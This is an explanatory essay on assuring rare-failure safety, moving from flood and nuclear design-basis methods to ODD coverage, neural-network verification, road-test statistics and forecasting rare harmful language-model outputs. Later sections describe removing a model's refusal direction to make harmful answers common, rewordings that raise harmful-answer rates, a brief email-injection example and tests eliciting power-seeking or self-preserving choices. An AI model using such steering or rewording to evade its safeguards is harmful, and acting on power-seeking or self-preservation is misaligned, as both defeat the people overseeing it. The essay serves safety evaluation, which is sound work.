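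The result also depends on how the engineer measures severity. For heat, Klügel doubles the radiation that passes from the air to an object at 30°C, which turns a record of 36.5°C into a predicted 42.6°C. If the object were at 20°C, the same formula would give 50.7°C. The plant raised its design temperature to 45°C, well above the conventional 40.1°C but well below 50.7°C. Klügel recommends the method as a supplementary check on conventional studies, and it can work as one because it makes engineers consider an event larger than any they have recorded. But the probabilities he attaches to that event are unreliable.

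### Preparing for a breach

A common reply to calculations with heavy tails is that real magnitudes have limits. A river basin can hold only so much rain, and an insurer can't lose more than it has insured. The blog post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* imagines a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month and claims of about N million dollars once every N^1.5 months, and calculates its expected profit as minus infinity. A commenter answers that claims could not exceed some maximum, such as $10 billion, so the company would be profitable.

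Both seem to be wrong about the numbers. If claims of at least N million dollars come once every N^1.5 months, the tail index is 1.5 and the mean is finite. If the power law also holds from $1 million upwards, claims average $3 million a month, so the insurer loses half a million dollars a month. A cap of $10 billion would lower that average by only about $20,000 a month.

A physical limit helps most when it is close to the design level. With α = 1.5, a limit at twice the design level reduces the mean overshoot from 2L to about 0.6L, but a limit at ten times the design level reduces it only to about 1.4L. Designers who rely on a physical limit therefore need to know roughly where it is.

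Designers can also prepare for events larger than the design event. Miller and colleagues wanted the NRC to bring its scattered rules for such events together as "extended design-basis" requirements. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the NRC had required plants to have ways of cooling the reactor even if a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the site. Such plans don't depend on predicting the cause of the damage. In December 2013, more than two years after the task force reported, NRC staff were still seeking the commissioners' approval of a response to this recommendation (Satorius, 2013, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1*).

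A second layer of protection protects less if the same event can defeat both layers. In February 2017, high flows damaged the main spillway of the Oroville Dam in California. When the operators used the emergency spillway, erosion threatened to undermine it too, and about 190,000 people had to leave their homes. The designers had treated failures of the two spillways as independent, but Montanari and colleagues trace both to high flows and poor maintenance. If each of two spillways fails in one flood in 100 and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same flood once in 10,000 floods. If the emergency spillway fails half the time when the main one does, both will fail once in 200 floods.

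Nuclear engineers also try to avoid cliff-edge effects, which are sharp jumps in harm when conditions go slightly beyond the design basis. Miller and colleagues were particularly concerned about flooding because a slightly higher water level can have much worse consequences. Suppose a plant has three cooling pumps, any one of which can keep the reactor safe, and all three stand 6 metres above the sea. A wave of 6.1 metres disables them all. If the engineers move two of the pumps to 9 and 12 metres, only a wave above 12 metres disables all three. Suppose also that a wave passes 6 metres once in 1,000 years on average. If wave heights have an exponential tail, such a wave has a 0.1% chance of passing 12 metres. With a power-law tail and α = 1.5, the chance is 35%. Raising the pumps helps much less in that case, but the engineers don't need to know α for it to help.

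### Designing for the worst distribution in a set

If the designers don't know the distribution, they can choose a set of plausible ones and design for the worst of them. This is called distributionally robust design. In symbols, they choose a design d that solves

min over d of [max over P in 𝒫 of E_P(loss(d, X))]

Here 𝒫 is the set of distributions, and E_P is the average loss if P is the true one.

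For a flood wall, a simple version fixes the exceedance frequency instead of minimizing the loss. Suppose the designers know the 10-year level well and believe the tail is Pareto with α between 1.2 and 2. The 1,000-year level is then 100^(1/α) times the 10-year level, which is 10 times at α = 2 and 46 times at α = 1.2. The robust wall has to withstand the higher level. If the designers had considered only an exponential tail starting from zero, they would have designed for 3 times the 10-year level. The method protects only against errors within the assumed set of tails, and that protection may be very expensive.

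Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, propose this approach for AI agents that place orders, route vehicles or balance power grids. Testers would start from the distribution of ordinary conditions and use a generative model to shift it towards the least favourable distribution within set limits. They would then test the agent on scenarios from the shifted distribution. The proposal is conceptual, so it is not evidence that the method works for such agents. The method is most promising where the conditions are quantities such as demand or delay, because testers can say which shifts are plausible, such as a doubling of a supplier's delay.

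Limits are harder to set for photographs or emails. Testers could limit how many pixels may change, but that limit could exclude a large, harmless change in brightness and still allow a change of a few pixels that removes the red light from a school bus.

### Inputs without a scale of severity

Design-basis methods depend on a structure that withstands a severe event also withstanding milder ones of the same kind. A wall that can hold back 6 metres of water can also hold back 5, so its designers can analyse one large flood and cover all the smaller ones of that kind. Neural networks come with no such guarantee. The landing camera, for instance, might cope with heavy rain and fail in a drizzle, so a test at the edge of the envelope is evidence only about performance at the edge.

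A better scale than rainfall would have to rank inputs by how badly the system handles them, and developers would need to know the ranking before they tested the inputs. Distance from the training data may not do this, because an image of a damp road may be very close to familiar images and still cause an error. Klügel's choice of 30°C shows that a scale can be partly arbitrary even for air temperature, and there is no agreed scale for images and text.

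An input that looks mild can also have the worst consequences. Dai and colleagues cite Waymo's recall over school buses as an example of a rare, high-consequence scenario, but a stopped school bus is a common sight, not an extreme of size, speed or weather. Designing the cars for the heaviest rain and densest traffic on record would not have revealed the fault. Similarly, an email that tells an agent to forward a price list may be shorter and plainer than the thousands of messages the agent handles correctly.

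The harm that follows from an input is easier to rank than the input itself, because harm can be measured in money or injuries. Statisticians can fit extreme-value distributions to such outcomes, and researchers have used similar methods to forecast rare failures of language models. A company might use a return level for losses to decide how much insurance to buy. Engineers can use a river's return level to decide how high to build, but they couldn't use a return level for losses to decide which inputs to fix.

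Nuclear engineers also understand what they build better than AI developers do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and finds that all of them combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for others. The paper recommends that AI developers do the same, but a network's behaviour comes from automated training, so its developers have no blueprint from which to calculate that it will withstand a given input. The paper therefore calls for research into AI systems that can be proved safe.

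Some of the engineers' replies are easier to apply to AI systems because they don't require a scale for inputs. A company can place a hard limit on harm, for example by restricting how fast a delivery robot moves or how much an agent may spend in a day. This creates a bound where there may be no natural one, and the designers know exactly where it is. The discussion below *What's Hard About Long Tails?* includes the case of Knight Capital, a large trading firm. On 1 August 2012, somebody accidentally connected a component that generated random test orders to the real stock market. The firm took about 45 minutes to correct the mistake, and by then it was ruined. A limit on total trading, enforced by a separate program, could have stopped the orders much earlier without recognising what was wrong with them. However, limits on actions do not prevent harm from a chatbot's answers.

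For some hazards, designers need both a physical limit and tests of perception. A robotaxi company, for example, could choose a design depth for water on the road and build its cars to cross anything shallower. The cars would still have to recognise deeper water and stop. A car may do so when the surface is rough and brown, but fail when it is still and reflects the sky. Depth determines how much damage the water can do but not how hard it is to recognise, so the company would have to test different surfaces at each depth.

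## Coverage and proof inside the envelope

A test at the edge of the envelope is evidence only about the edge, so a neural network's developers need evidence from every part of the envelope. They can organise this evidence by splitting each parameter's range into intervals, called bins. A cell combines one bin from each parameter, for example a height of 20 to 30 metres, rain of 1 to 2 mm an hour and daylight. Coverage is the share of cells for which the developers have data or test evidence.

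### Counting the cells

An ODD with ten parameters, each divided into five bins, has

5^10 = 9,765,625 cells

At one simulated test a minute, visiting each cell once would take more than 18 years. Testers can instead make sure that every pair of values appears in some test. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten parameters, and each choice has 5 × 5 combinations of bins:

45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs

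A single test includes 45 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. Testers call this pairwise testing.

Most combinations of three or more values remain untested. Forty tests can include at most 4,800 of the 15,000 combinations of three values, and 40 of the 9,765,625 cells. For the air taxi, a pairwise set would include a landing at night in rain, one in rain with the camera tilted, and one at night with the camera tilted. It might not include a landing with all three, although gusts make that combination more common than it would be if the three conditions were independent.

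The case for pairwise testing comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from NIST, the US standards institute, describes studies in which one or two parameters caused most failures. For example, a fault might appear only if altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. NIST (2016) also reports that no known failure had involved more than six parameters, and suggests testing all combinations of three to six values for stronger assurance. With ten parameters and five bins each, covering every combination of six values takes at least 15,625 tests. Running that many is feasible in simulation but reaches only 0.16% of the cells.

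An archived NIST page calls this evidence "certainly not conclusive". It comes from six studies, and in one of them, on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, researchers had planted the errors themselves. The limit of six interacting inputs may not apply to a neural network, because programmers don't write conditions on specific inputs, such as altitude and volume, into it, and its output usually depends on all its inputs at once.

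### Covering every cell of VerticalCAS

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) require at least one test in every relevant cell. They make this feasible by first removing cells they consider impossible or harmless. Their case study is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. It has five inputs: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice.

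The method begins with parameter grouping, which merges related parameters. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation could become one parameter with fewer bins. Grouping can hide an important difference, such as that between sleet and rain, so Stefani and colleagues recommend temporarily splitting a group to check for new dangerous behaviour. VerticalCAS has so few parameters that they skipped this step.

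Dependency analysis then distinguishes relations that follow from physics from those that engineers can only estimate from data. Unlike a physical law, statistics can show only that a combination is rare, not that it is impossible, so leaving it out on statistical grounds would need the certifying authority's agreement. In VerticalCAS, the important relations follow from the geometry of the encounter.

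The third step turns these relations into constraints. Stefani and colleagues count it as a conflict if the aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other vertically. The intruder flies level, and the other aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. With τ seconds left, a conflict is possible only if the present difference in altitude is at most

100 + 53τ feet

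With 10 seconds left, the limit is about 630 feet, so the constraint removes cells with a larger difference. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit exceeds the 1,500 feet that the ODD allows, so the constraint removes nothing. Overall, it removes about a fifth of the cells. A second constraint removes half of what remains, the encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

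The last step before testing is criticality-based discretization, in which engineers use narrower bins where a small difference matters more for safety. For VerticalCAS, the researchers assumed criticality was the same throughout each range, so they used equal bins of 30 feet, 200 feet a minute and one second. The five inputs give 55,296,000 cells. Holding the intruder in level flight and ignoring the previous advice cuts this to 192,000, and applying the two constraints removes 60.2% of those, leaving 76,416.

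Stefani and colleagues then compared the cells with 1.97 million recorded states from earlier simulations.

| | Cells | Cells with data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the two constraints | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After the two constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

Coverage was low because nobody had designed those simulations to fill cells, and the constraints removed more than two-thirds of the cells they did fill. The more useful result is a list of the 74,415 relevant cells without data. Engineers can run new simulations under the conditions each cell describes and repeat the analysis until the list is empty. One simulated flight passes through many cells, so this would take far fewer flights than there are cells.

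Full coverage is stricter than pairwise coverage, which EASA's guidance anticipates, according to the group's later paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). The difference matters in VerticalCAS, where an aircraft 1,000 feet below the intruder, climbing at 2,000 feet a minute with 30 seconds left, will reach the intruder's altitude just as they meet. A pairwise set would include each pair of these values but might never include all three together.

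### What the reduction leaves out

Stefani and colleagues claim that their reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but the second constraint removes some. Suppose an aircraft is 40 feet below the intruder and descending at 300 feet a minute, 10 seconds before they pass. It will descend another 50 feet, so they will pass 90 feet apart, which the study counts as a conflict. The constraint removes this encounter because the gap is growing. It also removes encounters in which the aircraft would separate safely without advice but come into conflict if the system wrongly told the pilot to climb, an error that a tester would want to check for.

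The much larger cut, from 55 million cells to 192,000, also leaves out conditions that could matter. A real intruder may climb or descend, and if both aircraft can do so at 3,200 feet a minute, the altitude limit at 10 seconds rises from about 630 feet to about 1,170. The previous advice is also an input to the system, so it may affect the next advice even if the geometry is the same. An empty list of missing cells would therefore show that the system had been tested against level intruders, but not against climbing ones.

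Filling the cells doesn't ensure that the data have the right mix of conditions either. In the later paper, Stefani and colleagues looked at altitude difference alone, over a wider range, and found data in almost 90% of the bins. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution was much more spread out. The match was a "fail" on one statistical measure and "good" on another. The target was an assumption based on expert judgement, so the mismatch could be due to a fault in the target.

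### Proof for every input in a region

A covered cell may contain only one test. Formal verification of a neural network proves that the output stays within stated bounds for every input in a region, including untested ones. The region is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable.

The simplest method calculates an interval for each step of the network. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a and b, and output y:

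a = max(0, x) lies in [0, 1], and b = max(0, −x) lies in [0, 1]

so y = a + b lies in [0, 2]

The intervals prove that y stays below 3, but they are too wide to show whether it stays below 1.5. The true value of y never exceeds 1, because a and b are never both positive, but the calculation doesn't keep track of that relation. The tool can recover it by splitting the region at zero. In each half, one of the neurons is zero, so y is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

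Every neuron that might need such a split can double the number of cases, and real networks have hundreds to millions of neurons. Better tools therefore get tighter results by bounding each neuron's output with sloping lines that depend on the input, and they split only where necessary. A tool may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement), or run out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six sets of problems show how much its performance varied.

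| Network's task | Parameters in the network | Region | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft to turn (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight values | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | A box around rewordings of a sentence | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Classifying images (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel value may change by 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
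| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Recognising indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Classifying images (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties, some of which involved changing a single pixel value, for a network with 138 million parameters. It settled only 123 of 200 problems for vision transformers less than a thousandth of that size, because transformers contain more complicated operations. Large language models are also transformers, but have billions of parameters.

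The competition's organisers and contributors chose many of the problems to be difficult, so the table doesn't show how often a typical image would pass. Networks trained specifically to be easy to verify give a better indication. One classified 83.5% of 10,000 small test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of them that the answer would stay the same if every pixel value changed by 2/255.

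ACAS Xu, which belongs to the same family of systems as VerticalCAS, is the most encouraging case for aviation. It has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Early attempts to verify some of its properties took days or never finished, but three tools have now settled all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. In such a system, a coverage cell is also a box of network inputs, so engineers could replace the single test in a cell with a proof for the whole cell. They would first have to specify which advice is acceptable there.

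### How far to trust the proofs

Verification tools can be faulty. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a set of problems designed to expose such errors. For the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than any other tool. Those results may be correct, but the people who set the problems had removed those with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proven" would have got the same score.

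Many tools calculate with exact numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds them, so an output very close to the limit may satisfy the requirement in the proof and break it in operation. Ladner and colleagues note that this can still happen in borderline cases under the competition's stricter rules. In the long term, they want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

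### Parameters that nobody listed

Coverage measures only the parameters listed in the ODD. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe a drone that stands in for an air taxi and uses a camera to detect people at its landing spot. Its ODD limits altitude, speed, pitch and roll. They acknowledge that brightness and time of day also belong in the ODD, but leave them out of the study. Dividing each of the four listed parameters into five bins gives 625 cells, and a team could fill every cell on sunny afternoons and report 100% coverage without ever flying the detector at dusk.

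Even when every cell is covered, failures can also lie between the test points. Suppose VerticalCAS gives bad advice in 1% of a cell. A single test at a random point in that cell has a 99% chance of missing the failure. The cell counts as covered either way, because the criterion requires only that a scenario reach it. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

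### A pedestrian in unusual clothing

A proof covers every input in a region, including those between test points, but the region must be defined mathematically. That is easy for "each pixel value may change by 1/255", but no formula separates images that show a pedestrian in unusual clothing from images that don't. Allowing each pixel a range wide enough to turn a grey coat into a yellow raincoat would let the coat's pixels take almost any value. The region would then include images in which those pixels show empty road, and a network that correctly responded to the missing coat might violate the requirement being proved.

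Most proofs therefore cover changes that are easy to describe. In the competition's indoor-object problems, the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by about 0.00025 degrees. *Science of Safe AI (2025)*, the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that attacks studied in computer vision often involve bounded pixel changes, while practical disturbances come from rain, fog or alterations to the scene. It concludes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning.

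One way round this is to attach an image generator to the network. Another set of competition problems uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, joined to a generator that draws the camera's view from four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. With so few inputs, a box is easy to write down, and several tools settled all 60 problems. Someone could try the same with a generator that draws pedestrians in different clothes. The proof would cover every image the generator can produce within the box, but it would not cover people in high-visibility vests if the generator never draws them.

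Proofs about text have a similar weakness. For the sentence problems in the table, researchers used a language model to turn each sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, then drew the smallest box that contained them. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

### Making the gap explicit

Both methods are still valuable because they show what remains untested or unproved. A company that reports a billion test miles has not shown which conditions those miles missed. With Stefani and colleagues' list, a regulator can see which cells are missing and ask for tests in them. If a verification tool runs out of time, the engineers know which region and requirement remain unsettled, and if it finds a counterexample, they have an input to investigate.

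Proofs can also cover far more inputs than tests. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10^1,466 possible images. They all look alike to a person, but there are far too many to test one by one.

A list of these gaps can include only conditions that the written specification describes, so dusk would not appear on the list for Torens and colleagues' detector. For each gap on the list, developers can test the cell, try to prove that the system behaves acceptably throughout it, or remove it from the ODD. If the VerticalCAS researchers had removed every untested cell, they would have kept less than 3% of the relevant ones, so narrowing the ODD would make sense for them only after many more tests.

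## Estimating failure probabilities too small to observe

Covering every cell does not give a failure rate, and the conditional claim needs one. The most direct evidence is a long run of trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np reaches −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

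failure rate < 3/n

To support Koopman's target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a critical mishap. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 contains a more general form of this rule, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain. If A is the highest acceptable rate and α is the chance of wrongly passing a system that exceeds it, the distance to drive without a failure is

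τ = −ln(α)/A

One example is an emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason. The rate of these false activations must not exceed the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, which engineers can take from traffic statistics.

The test often fails systems that are safer than the target. A car that exactly meets the target has a 5% chance of passing, a car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even a car ten times as safe fails about one time in four. If a failure occurs, the testers can't extend the test, because giving a bad system extra chances would raise its odds of passing above 5%. They can decide before the test starts to allow one failure, but then they need 474 million miles instead of 300 million.

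The bound holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same throughout, and the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in use. A million laps of one circuit in dry weather are not a million independent trials. Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count to zero. If the company drove its 300 million miles in a dry city, the result is weak evidence about the failure rate in a wet one.

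### Shortening the road test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the test distance. One uses the fact that most needless braking hurts nobody, because an injury requires another driver to be close behind, fail to stop in time and hit the car hard enough. If the chances of these three steps are 1 in 5, 1 in 10 and 1 in 2, only one needless braking in 100 causes an injury. The brake may then misfire 100 times as often as the acceptable rate of injuries, and the test shrinks from 300 million miles to 3 million. This reduction depends on the three estimates being accurate. If following drivers actually fail to stop 3 times in 10, the test should have been three times as long.

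A second method splits the failure into stages and estimates each separately. A car brakes needlessly only after its software wrongly predicts a collision, and most wrong predictions don't lead to braking. Suppose the software makes one wrong prediction every million miles, and one in 100 leads to braking. Engineers can measure the first rate quickly because wrong predictions are common, then multiply the two figures to get one needless braking per 100 million miles. If they have 97.5% confidence in each factor, they have at least 95% confidence in the product. The second factor is harder to measure because doing so on the road takes extra driving. Engineers could instead replay recordings from an older model of car, but they would have to show that the new software makes the same kinds of wrong prediction on them.

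Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing even more. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. Testers can check each sensor's miss rate with about 30,000 obstacles. But fog or an odd-shaped trailer may cause both sensors to miss, just as high flows damaged both spillways at Oroville, so most of the work is showing that the sensors fail independently.

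Betschinske and colleagues found that every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. They also cite a draft international document, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a driver need about as much road testing as today's supervised systems. For such cars, the usual calculation gives a test distance too long to drive. If regulators accept the shorter distance, other evidence will have to support most of the claim about rare failures.

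### Sampling failures on purpose

Testers can see more failures by testing in dangerous conditions, but they then have to correct for having chosen those conditions. Importance sampling is one way to make that correction exactly.

Imagine a car that collides only when the vehicle ahead brakes violently. This happens in one encounter in 10,000, and the car collides in a tenth of those cases, so the true collision rate is 1 in 100,000. A thousand ordinary simulations would show no collision 99% of the time. The testers instead make the vehicle ahead brake violently in half of their simulations, which is 5,000 times as often as in real traffic. Each collision therefore counts as 1/5,000 of a collision. In 1,000 simulations they expect 500 cases of violent braking and 50 collisions, which gives

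(50 × 1/5,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 100,000

The estimate will typically be within about 14% of the truth. Ordinary sampling would need more than 5 million simulations to do as well.

The method can give very inaccurate estimates if the testers have misjudged where the failures are. If the same car also collides in one ordinary encounter in 100,000, perhaps because it sometimes overlooks a pale trailer, the true rate rises to 2 in 100,000. Only 500 of the simulations are ordinary encounters, so the testers will almost certainly see no such collision and will report half the true rate. If they do see one, it counts as two collisions because ordinary encounters are under-represented in the simulations, and the estimate is about 100 times the true rate. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but that is of little use to a company that runs the test once.

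In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used software to find dangerous conditions. They simulated a car and five other vehicles on about 2 km of motorway in California, and trained neural networks on traffic recordings to imitate how people drive there. For each run they recorded how close, in seconds, the car came to a collision. The software typically kept the most dangerous 1% to 20% of runs and made similar starting positions, speeds and driving styles more likely in the next round. After several rounds, they calculated the estimate from a final set of runs, reweighted as above.

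This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, with larger gains for rarer events. The gain was similar for a car that steered mainly by laser scanner and for one that used a camera, and the testers didn't need access to either driving system's internals. A factor of 20 is useful but small compared with the gap between a few thousand simulations and one mishap in 100 million miles. Running many simulations at once, faster than real time, contributed more than the sampling method to the overall speed-up over road testing.

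As O'Kelly and colleagues point out, the resulting probability is meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic is right. In the braking example, if violent braking happens once in 10,000 encounters in the model but once in 1,000 on the road, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations does not correct the error.

### Rare answers from a language model

A second source of rare failures is that a language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models. They first had each model choose the most probable word at every step, then drew 10,000 random answers to each question.

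| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, most probable words | Questions with at least one in 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter in the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of the questions. The figures for the safer models show that the judge wrongly flags a smaller share of their answers than that, but some of the failures may still be false alarms.

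Generating ten thousand answers per question takes a lot of computation, so the team used importance sampling. They first recorded each model's internal values as it processed harmful and harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction associated with refusing. They then made an unsafe version of the model by partly removing that direction while it writes, which makes harmful answers much more common. Software can calculate how probable any given answer is under both versions. If the original model would write a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in 100, each appearance in the unsafe version's output counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

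Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but more of them are ones the original model would almost never write. Those answers carry little weight, so the estimate becomes erratic. The team therefore also mixed in some of the original model's word choices, or switched back to the original model after the first few words. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the questions.

With 1,000 answers per question, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples across all their tests, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested on 20 questions, and helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

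The check is weakest for the rarest failures. If 10 of 10,000 ordinary answers are harmful, the true probability could be anywhere from half the measured value to nearly double it. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answers, and the comparison left out every question for which that happened. One estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible number of ordinary answers could confirm.

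Small changes of wording also had large effects. The team had another model write 25 rewrites of each of 309 of the questions, none of them meant to trick the target model. For the question with an estimate of 5 in a trillion, the worst rewrite had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. Picking the worst of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, but ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. On 100 questions with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the originals and to 61% of the worst rewrites. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings of the same question.

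To predict the risk from new questions, developers can look at how the estimates vary across many questions. If F(τ) is the share of evaluated questions whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of the evaluated questions exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new questions will exceed it is 63%. Angell and colleagues tested the formula by estimating F from 30% of the rewrites, and the predictions agreed well with the other 70%. However, they split the rewrites at random, so both groups contained rewrites of the same questions, which made the test easier than predicting new topics. The formula also can't give a useful estimate when τ is above the highest probability in the evaluation set.

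### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond that highest value. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a response to it shows a given behaviour. A query may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 without producing the behaviour in a test, so harmless responses can still contain information about risk. They forecast the largest elicitation probability among n deployment queries from an evaluation set much smaller than n.

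The first step turns each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, although p can't exceed 1. The method assumes that the scores have an exponential tail, the ξ = 0 case of the distributions that flood engineers fit to annual maxima. The logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ then follows a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

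Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n), satisfies ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, so

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The last formula appears in the paper with the sign of b reversed. Turning Q(n) back into a probability gives the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

In the following example, a developer evaluates 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. The last column gives the chance of at least one failure if the model responds once to each query.

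| Queries | Score Q(n) | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 1 in 15 | 74% |

An ordinary evaluation, with one response to each of the 1,000 queries, would almost certainly find no failures. By the 3/n rule, that would support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. The average rate estimated from the fitted line is about 1.3 in a million. About nine-tenths of that comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, most of which would not be in the evaluation set.

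The developer can also use the line to estimate how common queries are that elicit the behaviour more than half the time. In this example, the estimate is about one query in 2.4 billion. That rate matters to a company that handles billions of queries a day, but the estimate is a very long extrapolation from a line fitted to 1,000 queries.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, the behaviour was writing one fixed sentence containing a piece of the forbidden information, because software can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence without sampling any responses. They made forecasts from small random samples of the queries and compared them with results from larger samples. They also tried a simpler forecast that fits a normal curve to all the scores, not just the highest ten.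 The errors below are averaged on a logarithmic scale and converted to factors, so a factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Queries evaluated | Queries in deployment | Error, ten highest scores | Error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query, fixed sentence | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 47 | 235 |
| Chance of at least one failure, fixed sentence | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 19 | 330 |
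| Share of queries above a set probability, one keyword | 100–1,000 | – | 6 | 4,500 |
| Worst query, sampled responses | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 1.5 | – |
| Worst instructions, multiple-choice questions | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The last row comes from a different experiment. Jones and colleagues wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants, such as a patient medical adviser or a practical sales assistant, and tested whether each would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. The small error in this row is less impressive than it looks, because the probability of choosing one of two answers is seldom tiny. They also caution that a model's choice in a quiz may not match its behavior in open-ended work.

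A minority of very bad forecasts account for much of the average error factor of 47. When the team forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the results were within a factor of ten. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones, and forecasts for the fixed sentence were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve. The 500,000-query deployments are a weaker test than their size suggests, because the team made them by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries.

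The test with sampled responses is the closest to real use because it counted any response with a key term anywhere in it. When no evaluated query elicited the behaviour more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. It needed 100 to 500 responses per query. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates here, which require fewer samples and would let developers forecast harmful answers of any wording.

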